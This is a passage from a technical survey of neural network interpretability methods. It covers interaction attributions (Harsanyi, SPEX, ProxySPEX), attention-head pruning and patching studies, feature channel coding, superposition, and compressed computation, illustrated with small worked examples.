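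Yet among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the prediction score to shared interactions. This measure counts only what remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. If the shared interactions add up to 3 and the others to +10 and −9, the measure gives the shared interactions 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the others have a total strength of 19, over six times as much. Lou and colleagues note that they did not test larger models or the best closed ones, and that they looked at single words instead of longer answers.

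Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning five language models with three to eight billion parameters. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions among large groups of words, most of which cancelled out and had no counterpart in a different model. Further training added new interactions of the same kind, while the gap between training and test errors grew. They suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training. Developers can already do this by watching the test error, so interactions would be worth computing only if they gave an earlier or more specific warning.

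Both studies treat interactions that cancel out as noise, which is not always justified. Interactions of 5 and −5 together add nothing to the full output, but if they involve different words, masking a word that belongs to only one of them changes the output by 5.

The strongest evidence against stable patterns comes from Qin and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the sparsity theorem. They gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When a change altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions switched sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions switched sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while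 the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues infer that the models' internal logic is unstable. The logic may also stay much the same while the interactions are an unstable measure of it, especially since the largest groups were the least stable. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at the activations inside the models.

### Are these the network's own concepts?

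Zhang, Ren and Lou suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because the same ones recur across inputs and models. They divided faces wearing glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and found that the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the salient ones in an average photograph. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%. This is good evidence that the interactions are not random. But the comparison with neurons is unfair, because people chose the parts to match across images. Every network also receives the same parts, while the twelfth neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another.

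The results also depend on what replaces a masked part. Cheng and colleagues replace an image patch with its average over all images. In language models, the group uses a vector meant to carry no information. Suppose "never" and "fails" each occur in half of all reviews, so each input averages 0.5. If 0.5 replaces a masked word in the review network, the outputs are −1.5 with both words masked, 1 with only "never" visible, 0.5 with only "fails" visible and 3 with both visible. The network's most important interaction is now 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the effect of "never" is 2.5 instead of −1, even though the network is the same.

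Masked inputs are also unlike anything the network saw in training. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that masked regions can influence a network's mistakes more than visible ones do. This may have happened in the BEN experiments, when a black patch led the network to call a white stork a "black stork". In one of the group's two replies, Ren and colleagues argue that partly hidden objects are common in practice, so a well-trained network should cope with masking. But objects in photographs are hidden by other objects, not by patches of average colour, and few sentences are missing half their words.

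The second reply is to learn a better replacement value. According to Ren and colleagues, the group's method for this looks for the value that makes the interactions sparsest. In the review network, this rule would select 0.5 over 0, because 0.5 leaves two terms instead of three, and that choice would hide the interaction. Sparsity is also weaker evidence about a network if the researchers chose the masking to produce it.

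The results also depend on the choice of parts. Computing exact interactions among n parts takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, so the researchers pick about ten words, phrases or image patches and leave everything else visible. For photographs, Zhang, Ren and Lou used the ten most active of 25 blocks. For language models, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. Any interaction with an unselected part then looks like an effect of the selected parts alone. For instance, if "fails" always stays visible, "never" has an effect of 5 and no interactions. If "never fails" counts as one phrase, it has a single effect of 3. To reduce the computation, the group points to faster approximate methods, including SPEX.

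Even with fixed parts and a fixed mask, the split into AND and OR terms is not unique. All four rows of this table reproduce every output of the review network, with zeros as the masking values:

| Split | "never" | "fails" | Either word (OR) | Both words (AND) | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −1 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| OR terms only | 5 | 4 | −6 | 0 | 15 |
| Smallest total, first version | 0 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
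| Smallest total, second version | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 7 |

The group's rule would select one of the last two rows or a mixture of them, so it doesn't determine whether "never" has a term of its own. But only the first row matches how the network works, since h₁ contributes −1 for "never" and −2 for "fails", and h₂ contributes 6 when both are present. The rule excludes that row because its total is larger.

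Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does. They describe their method as a projection of the network's patterns onto interactions, which is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. The claim that the network itself uses these terms is much stronger and would need evidence from its neurons as well as its outputs.

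## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding interactions among hundreds of words or attention heads

Zhang's group usually computes Harsanyi interactions among only about ten parts, because exact results take so many runs of the network. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed two methods for inputs with hundreds of parts. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX, which can handle texts of over 1,000 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs and also applies the method to attention heads inside a language model.

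### Fourier coefficients of the masked output function

Both methods use a Fourier transform of the masked output function f instead of the Möbius transform. Every group of parts T gets one coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summed over every set S of visible parts

An output gets a plus sign if an even number of the group's parts are visible, and a minus sign if the number is odd. In the film review network, the output is 0 with neither word visible, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 3 with both.

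| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| no words | (0 − 1 − 2 + 3)/4 | 0 |
| "never" | (0 + 1 − 2 − 3)/4 | −1 |
| "fails" | (0 − 1 + 2 − 3)/4 | −0.5 |
| both | (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 | 1.5 |

Adding the coefficients with the same sign rule recovers the outputs. With both words visible, the output is 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.

One can also convert the coefficients into Möbius interactions:

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over every group T that contains S

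For the pair, this gives 4 × 1.5 = 6, the interaction between "never" and "fails". For "never" alone, it gives −2 × (−1 + 1.5) = −1. In a longer text, four times a pair's own coefficient is the pair's interaction averaged over all combinations of the other words, while the Möbius interaction is that interaction when all the other words are masked.

Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise. Each coefficient is an average over all the outputs, so random errors partly cancel instead of building up as they do in Möbius interactions among many parts.

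The squared coefficients, except the one for no words, also add up to the variance of the outputs. In the example, the variance is 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.5. The two single words account for 1.25 of this, so a formula with one number per word can explain at most 5/14 of the variance.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, one for each group of words. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these belong to small groups. It can then find them without listing all the groups, much as a receiver reconstructs a message from a noisy signal.

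SPEX first runs the model on a specially chosen sample of masked inputs. The Fourier transform of this sample sorts the coefficients into bins and gives only the sum for each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient, but SPEX has to find out which group of words it belongs to. It therefore repeats the runs with certain words flipped from masked to visible or from visible to masked. A coefficient changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of words in its group, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.

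The review network is too small for this to save any runs, but it can illustrate the principle. Suppose the first run has neither word and the second has both. Half the sum of the two outputs equals the coefficient for no words plus the coefficient for the pair. Half the difference equals the sum of the coefficients for the two single words.

| Flipped word | First output | Second output | Bin 1: half the sum | Bin 2: half the difference |
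|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| "never" | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "fails" | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Flipping either word changes the sign of the value in bin 1 but not its size. The bin therefore contains one large coefficient, 1.5, which belongs to the pair. The value in bin 2 changes in size, so that bin contains more than one coefficient.

For 1,000 words, SPEX needs only 55 rounds of flips, compared with 1,000 if it flipped one word at a time, because it takes its flips from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Decoding is certain to identify the right group if the number of words in it plus the number of signs reversed by noise is at most five. SPEX does this for three independent samples with 256 bins each. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bin in every sample. This may leave another coefficient alone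 in its bin, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

For 1,000 words, SPEX needs 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, while the text contains about 8 trillion groups of five words. Methods that list every group of up to d parts take time that grows roughly as nᵈ. The time for SPEX grows roughly as s × d × n, where s is the number of large coefficients. If s stays the same, doubling the length of a text doubles the computing time for SPEX but multiplies it by about 32 for a method that lists all groups of up to five. SPEX still needs many runs to explain one output. Using 16 bins instead of 256 reduces the number to 2,688, but SPEX can then recover fewer coefficients.

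### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews rated by DistilBERT and on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and DROP, answered by a Llama model with three billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding numbers from a paragraph. For the questions, the output measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The table shows faithfulness as R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

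| Input | SPEX | All pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | – | 0.46 | −0.23 |

SHAP's scores are designed to add up to the full output, not to predict the outputs for masked inputs, so LIME is the fairer comparison. SPEX beats LIME in every case, but in the longest reviews single words already explain most of what SPEX explains. The "All pairs" column shows Faith-Banzhaf, which lists every pair and usually came close to SPEX where it was feasible. On HotpotQA questions with 8–15 sentences, it reached only 0.63, compared with 0.87 for SPEX. However, a version that lists all groups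 of up to four reached 0.84. SPEX's main advantage is therefore that it works on long inputs, where listing all the groups isn't feasible.

These tests also mask about half of each text at random, so high faithfulness doesn't guarantee good predictions for small edits.

In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so interactions can be checked without relying on masked outputs. SPEX's top interactions matched the marked sentences better than the exhaustive methods' top interactions did. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three was exactly the three that people had marked.

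Kang and colleagues also gave the modified trolley problem to the small Llama model, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time, about as rarely as GPT-4o mini. But the interactions involved different words, which suggests that the same mistake can have different causes in different models. These words included "you haven't yet" in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it contains a reason for the correct answer.

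### Large groups usually come with their subsets

Butler and colleagues also noticed that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. They measure this with the direct subset rate. For each group with one of the k largest coefficients, they remove one part at a time and calculate the share of the resulting groups that also have one of the k largest coefficients. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares.

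In their example, the four largest coefficients belong to the groups ∅ (no parts), {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group scores 1 by convention. Removing the only part of {1} or {2} leaves ∅, which is on the list, so both score 1. Removing part 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing part 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so this group scores ½. The rate is the average of the four scores, (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

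In 20 samples from film reviews and captioned photographs, the rate was above 80% for every k tested. Part of this high rate may come from the Fourier transform. Suppose the output is 8 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. The Möbius transform gives one interaction, for the triple, while the Fourier transform gives eight coefficients of size 1, for the triple and all its subsets, so the direct subset rate is 100%. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

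### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX uses this regularity to learn from fewer runs:

1. Mask random sets of parts, run the model on each masked input and record the output.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from which parts are visible. These are a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. In the tests on reviews and captions, about 200 were enough.
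4. If it improves predictions on runs set aside for checking, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression.

Step 3 is exact and needs no further runs of the language model. It works back from the ends of a tree's branches to its first fork. At each fork, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of groups that exclude the word being tested, and half the difference (the masked branch minus the visible branch) gives the coefficients of groups that include it.

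Suppose a tree for the review network splits first on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" masked, the output is 0 if "fails" is masked and −2 if it is visible, which gives coefficients of −1 for no words and 1 for "fails". With "never" visible, the corresponding outputs are −1 and 3, and the coefficients are 1 and −2. Adding the two branches' coefficients and halving gives 0 for no words and −0.5 for "fails". Subtracting the second branch's coefficients from the first's and halving gives −1 for "never" and 1.5 for the pair, as in the first table.

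Trees are good at finding groups whose subsets also matter, because training always adds whichever fork most reduces the error next. They can miss an interaction if none of its parts helps prediction on its own. For example, if the output depends only on whether the number of visible words is odd or even, a first fork on any single word doesn't reduce the error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with groups of five whose subsets had no coefficients. SPEX doesn't need a group's subsets to matter.

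### Comparison with LASSO and SPEX

Butler and colleagues used four data sets:

| Data set | Task | Parts | Parts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | rate film reviews | words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA | answer questions from several articles | sentences | 64–128 |
| DROP | answer questions about a paragraph | words | 256–512 |
| MS-COCO | match images with captions | image patches and words | 60–85 |

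The models were DistilBERT for the reviews, CLIP for the captions and small Llama models for the questions, though the main text and the appendix name different Llama versions. The main comparison was with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each part one score and sets the weakest scores to zero.

ProxySPEX's faithfulness was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. Each part is either masked or visible, so anything that ProxySPEX's trees add to a sum of single scores must be an interaction. ProxySPEX's advantage is therefore good evidence that interactions matter in these tasks. When each method chose the parts whose removal should change the output most, removing ProxySPEX's choices changed it over 20% more than removing LASSO's.

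On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for models that are slower to run.

The parts can also be training examples. Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 networks that an earlier study had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a given test image, ProxySPEX found near-duplicates among the training images, whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It also found images of different classes that were more useful together than separately. They used a heuristic to select this second kind, and one selection included redundant images of birds.

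### Treating attention heads as features

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model released by Meta in 2024, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Butler and colleagues treated heads as parts that they could switch off, and measured how well the model answered multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They studied 96 heads at a time, in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each set of layers, they followed the same procedure:

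1. Choose a random subset of the 96 heads and set the outputs of the others to zero.
2. In each of the three layers, multiply the combined output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept. If 16 heads remain, for example, this doubles their output.
3. Record the model's accuracy on 120 questions. This accuracy is the value of f for that subset.
4. After 5,000 subsets, which take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, fit ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results.
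5. Use each fitted formula to choose the best heads to keep, and test the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

They also compared both methods with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. ProxySPEX's choices gave the highest test accuracy in all three sets of layers, at each of the three pruning levels shown. In their 2026 account, Butler and colleagues also report that pruning can raise accuracy on this task above the full model's. But with only 111 test questions, an accuracy of around 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. The consistent ranking is more convincing than any single difference, though all the comparisons use the same questions.

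The squared coefficients show how much of the variation in accuracy comes from single heads, from interactions within a layer and from interactions across layers. The shift from single heads in early layers to interactions in later ones came mostly from groups of heads in the same layer, even though only 1,488 of the 4,560 possible pairs among the 96 heads are in the same layer. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so these interactions must arise where later parts of the model combine those outputs.

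Rescaling may itself create some of the interactions. Suppose a layer has two heads that each contribute 1. If one is switched off, rescaling doubles the other's contribution to 2. Both together also contribute 2, so the measured interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the heads' effects add. With 32 heads and about half of them switched off, this distortion is probably small. It also occurs in every layer, so it can't easily explain the increase with depth.

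As with BEN, counting only whether answers change can make separate effects look like interactions. Repeating the analysis with the model's score for the correct answer would show how much this matters.

### What pruning shows about mechanism

Successful pruning shows that the remaining heads are enough for these questions and that the fitted formula can predict this. It doesn't show what a head computes or which information it passes on. It also doesn't show that the removed heads were inactive in the full model, because other heads may have compensated for their removal.

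Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that tests of single heads can be misleading. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They replaced a head's output with its output for a sentence with different names, rather than setting it to zero, and measured how much this changed the gap between the scores of the correct and wrong names.

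Replacing the output of head 9 in layer 9 reduced the gap by only 0.29. But when the whole model was processing the sentence with different names, restoring only this head's original output increased the gap by 2.58. The difference, −2.28, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model, calculated with the same four-term formula as for "never fails". Another head reduced the gap in the intact model but increased it when the main heads for copying names were disabled.

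*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result for the same task. Three heads, including head 9 in layer 9, showed almost no effect when tested one at a time but contributed in pairs. Both studies support Butler and colleagues' decision to remove heads in groups.

However, an interaction score doesn't explain why heads interact. In GPT-2, heads that detect repeated names and heads that favour the wrong name both interact positively with the rest of the model, but their interactions with a third type of head have opposite signs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret such differences because earlier researchers had already worked out what these heads do. ProxySPEX provides no such descriptions for Llama's heads. Its coefficients are also averages over versions of the model with about half of the selected heads missing, so they may not describe how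 the heads work together in the intact model. They can still suggest which groups of heads to investigate, for example by tracing circuits.

### Successors in 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a direct successor to ProxySPEX designed to remove two sources of error. The first is that calculating Fourier coefficients can take exponentially longer as trees get deeper, so ProxySPEX has to discard some of the information in them. ProxySHAP calculates the interactions directly from the ends of the branches, which is much faster for deep trees.

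The second is that the trees don't match the model perfectly. If they predicted 2 instead of 3 for a review with both words, the interaction would be 5 instead of 6. ProxySHAP can estimate the interaction in the trees' errors, here 1, and add it back. But this correction is noisy, especially for large groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of up to k parts. For triples among 100 parts, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

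Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models it explained were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but it also had lower errors on language and image models. When there were few parts, a simple regression with a term for each interaction was sometimes more accurate than ProxySHAP.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to the features found in a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations. It measures the share of the variation in behaviour that the summed effects of single features don't explain. For the two words in the review network, that share would be 9/14, or 64%.

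The results are still hard for people to use. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that interactions take more effort to understand than single scores, and 200 coefficients are a long explanation for one output. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes standards for judging such methods and lists SPEX among those that struggle to meet some of them, although Yu helped develop SPEX. One standard is testing on at least dozens of different tasks, whereas the original experiments on masked inputs used three data sets for SPEX and four for ProxySPEX.

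## Feature channel coding: reading Boolean computations from weights

ProxySPEX can identify attention heads that matter as a group, but not what they compute. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) try to read a computation from a network's weights without running the network. Their main hypothesis, feature channel coding, is that a network combines inputs by sending them to the same set of neurons. The evidence comes from small networks that compute logical formulas. A 2026 version for the machine learning conference ICLR is titled *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

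### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Features are properties that a network represents internally. Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this phenomenon and studied it in small ReLU networks.

Suppose a single number h must represent two features, f₁ and f₂, which are never negative and rarely occur together. The network can store h = f₁ − f₂ and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct if f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0, but if both features are 1, h is 0 and both are lost. Researchers call such errors interference. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that as two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variation. A linear readout leaves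 at least half of it unexplained.

Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose one neuron holds f₁ + f₂ before ReLU and another holds f₁ − f₂. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are as many neurons as features, and half the sum of the two values gives f₁ exactly. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition.

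A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as whether two of them are both present. Computing more of these new features than a layer has neurons is called computation in superposition. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, the theoretical work behind feature channel coding, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that this takes far more neurons than storing features does. If only a few features are present at once, the number that m neurons can represent grows exponentially with m, but the number of pairwise ANDs they can compute grows no faster than m²/log m. This limit applies to networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, given the right weights, so one particular list may need fewer neurons.

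### An AND spread over several neurons

A single neuron can compute an AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does in the film review network. For an AND of four inputs, the constant would be −3 instead of −1.

According to Adler and colleagues, trained networks give each AND a code, a set of several neurons, rather than its own neuron, which would be the simplest design. Every input to the AND has a substantial weight to every neuron in the set, each of these neurons computes the AND, and the output adds up their activations. Codes may overlap, so one neuron can be used for several ANDs. With sixteen neurons, there are 1,820 possible four-neuron codes, and two codes chosen at random share one neuron on average.

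*Computation in Superposition*, a post, describes two hand-built networks. The first recognises the names of eight famous athletes. Its inputs are first names and last names, and it has six neurons, each with a constant of −1. Each athlete's two names feed into the same three neurons, and four athletes share each neuron. "Peyton Manning" turns on neurons 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 3. "Peyton Ruth" turns on neurons 1 and 3, because Babe Ruth's code also contains them, but the total is only 2. A threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases. The number of neurons needed grows slowly with the number of athletes, and 12 are enough for 64 athletes.

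### Codes in a trained network

Adler and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on formulas that join several clauses by OR, each an AND of a few inputs. In a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons, they traced the codes for three clauses. The codes overlapped, so inputs from different clauses could together turn on a shared neuron and produce a false signal. Neurons with negative output weights, which Adler and colleagues call negative witnesses, cancelled these signals.

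A smaller, made-up network shows how this works. It computes (a AND b) OR (c AND d):

| Neuron | Weight for a | b | c | d | Constant | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The code for "a AND b" consists of neurons 1 and 2, and the code for "c AND d" consists of neurons 2 and 3. If a and b are on, neurons 1 and 2 are active and the output is 2. If a and c are on, neuron 2 is active even though neither clause is true. But a is on without b, so neuron 4 is also active and brings the output back to 0.

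*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour in networks trained on larger clauses. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) reports that, for clauses of four inputs, neurons with a positive output weight typically have four positive input weights, while those with a negative output weight typically have one positive and three negative. If the input weights of a neuron of the second kind are 1 and −1 and it has no constant, it is active when only its positive input is on, but not when all four are on, because 1 − 3 is below zero.

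### Recovering the formula from the weights

If the hypothesis is correct, the formula should be recoverable from the first layer's weights. For each input, Adler and colleagues list the absolute values of its weights to all the neurons, then calculate the correlation between every pair of lists. Inputs in the same clause should have large weights to the same neurons, so their lists should be highly correlated.

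In the made-up network, the correlation between absolute values is 1 for a and b and −0.61 for a and c. The absolute values are needed because a and b have opposite signs in the negative witnesses. Without absolute values, the correlation is −0.25 for a and b and 0.10 for a and c, so a would seem to belong with c.

Neural Interaction Detection also relies on inputs meeting at the same neurons, but it scores each neuron separately instead of comparing patterns across neurons.

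Recovery fails if the network was trained on too little data. A network can fit a small set of examples without learning the clauses, and then its weights may not contain the formula. Recovery should also be harder when an input belongs to several clauses, because its weights mix several codes.

There are easier ways to find such a small formula than reading the weights. If every clause has two inputs, one can turn on each of the 120 pairs of 16 inputs separately and see which pairs make the output positive. But the weights also show how the network computes the formula, including which clauses share neurons and are therefore likely to interfere.

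This method would miss some solutions. In a six-neuron network trained on the athlete task, a few neurons added evidence for famous names, as in the hand-built version. Others worked in pairs that added evidence against wrong combinations. Each first name has a score, such as 1 for "Babe" and 2 for "Peyton", and the matching last name has the opposite score. One neuron in the pair computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores. Both neurons output 0 for a famous name, while "Peyton Ruth" makes the first output 2 − 1 = 1.

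Two such neurons can memorise any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. But all first names have the same pattern of signs, and so do all last names. Only the sizes of the weights show which names belong together. Correlating those sizes doesn't help, because each name has the same absolute weight in both neurons, which leaves the correlation undefined.

With this trick, later layers can detect that a name is famous but not whose name it is, so a network that must recall facts about the athlete may have to use codes.

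### How many clauses fit

Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses. Errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons.

They explain this limit as a packing problem. Suppose a formula has j clauses of two inputs each, every code has l neurons, and the network has k neurons. Each of the 32 inputs belongs to 2j/32 = j/16 clauses on average. Its codes therefore take up about jl/16 of its k weights, a share of

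jl/(16k)

As this share grows, an input's codes overlap more with each other and with the codes for other clauses, and false signals become harder to cancel. When j equals k, the share is l/16 whatever the size of the network, so it is a quarter for codes of four neurons. The argument therefore explains why errors start at the same ratio of clauses to neurons in all three networks, provided that the codes don't get shorter as more clauses are added. It doesn't explain why errors start at this particular share.

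The result is also not evidence of computation in superposition in the strict sense, because a network with one neuron per clause could compute just as many clauses without errors.

Two of the three networks could in principle have done much better. A single neuron can handle all the clauses that share an input. For (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (a AND d), it can compute

ReLU(3a + b + c + d − 3)

The sum is at most 0 if a is off, and if a is on, the activation is the number of other inputs that are on. For 32 inputs, 31 such neurons can compute any formula made of two-input clauses, because each neuron can handle one input and all the clauses that pair it with inputs not yet handled. The networks with 32 and 64 neurons were therefore large enough for every formula in the experiment, so their errors come from the weights they learned.

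This weakens the claim in the ICLR version's abstract that the theory can "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's computational capacity depends on its size. Still, describing what training usually finds may be more useful for interpreting real networks than describing what the best possible weights could do.

### The extension to deeper networks

In the networks described so far, each input is a separate number. A later layer in a deep network instead receives features that earlier layers have already spread over many neurons. Adler and colleagues propose to treat such a layer's weight matrix W as a product:

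W = C × D

The matrix D decodes the features from the previous layer, and C maps them to their new codes. One would then look for codes in C.

W doesn't determine C, because for any invertible matrix R, the matrices CR and R⁻¹D have the same product as C and D. To find the right C, one has to know how the previous layer encodes its features.

In their experiments, Bebchuk and Shavit placed a matrix that mixes the inputs before the hidden layer, to imitate the effect of earlier layers. In their main example, the hidden layer's weights showed no visible structure, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix revealed the codes. This was possible because the researchers knew the mixing matrix and there was no ReLU between it and the hidden layer. In a real network, one would have to estimate the encoding first, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder.

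Adler and colleagues also tried formulas that join ORs with AND, networks with two to four outputs, and an example from vision. But Kodama and colleagues describe the framework as designed for two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their conclusions to small networks that compute Boolean formulas.

### Dense circuits when every pair matters

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on a related task, computing the AND of every pair among 100 inputs with three inputs on at a time. The standard set-up had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, and a linear readout computed the answers from the neurons' activations.

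The weights from the inputs to the neurons took two values. About three-quarters were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs x and y, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table shows their activations if all other inputs are off and the constant is 0.05:

| x | y | Both weights positive | Only x positive | Only y positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
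| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other inputs add noise, but the readout can average most of it away because each group contains many neurons.

The middle groups resemble negative witnesses, since they respond to one input without the other and count as evidence against the pair. But every neuron contributes to every AND, so no pair has its own small set of neurons. Even with as many neurons as pairs, training did not give each pair its own neuron.

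Newgas's circuit is therefore a counterexample to the idea that networks always use sparse codes. It is weaker evidence against feature channel coding for formulas, because Newgas's networks had to compute all the pairs, so no pair was more important than another, whereas a formula makes only certain pairs important.

The solution also depends on few inputs being on at once. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, the networks tended to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND. Some of these networks barely changed their first-layer weights during training and relied on the readout alone.

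According to a 2024 theoretical paper cited by Shi and colleagues, a suitable layer with random weights already contains enough information to read out every pairwise AND. Being able to read an AND from a layer therefore does not prove that the network learned to compute it.

### How the loss function changes the solution

A second group of studies concerns a 50-neuron network that must output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, few of which are nonzero at a time. In 2025, the researchers who introduced the task reported that the network had a lower error than one that computed 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest. This result looked like computation in superposition.

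Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason. The original design accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. The network did better by reproducing this mixture, and it lost its advantage when the researchers removed the mixture. A network already trained with the mixture also lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further on clean targets.

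Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the targets clean and changed the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. When trained on the usual squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well.

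To see why the exponent matters, suppose a network can either get 50 outputs right and miss the other 50 by 1, or miss all 100 by 0.75. The squared errors total 50 in the first case and 56 in the second, so ignoring half the functions is better. The fourth powers total 50 and 32, so sharing the neurons is better. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

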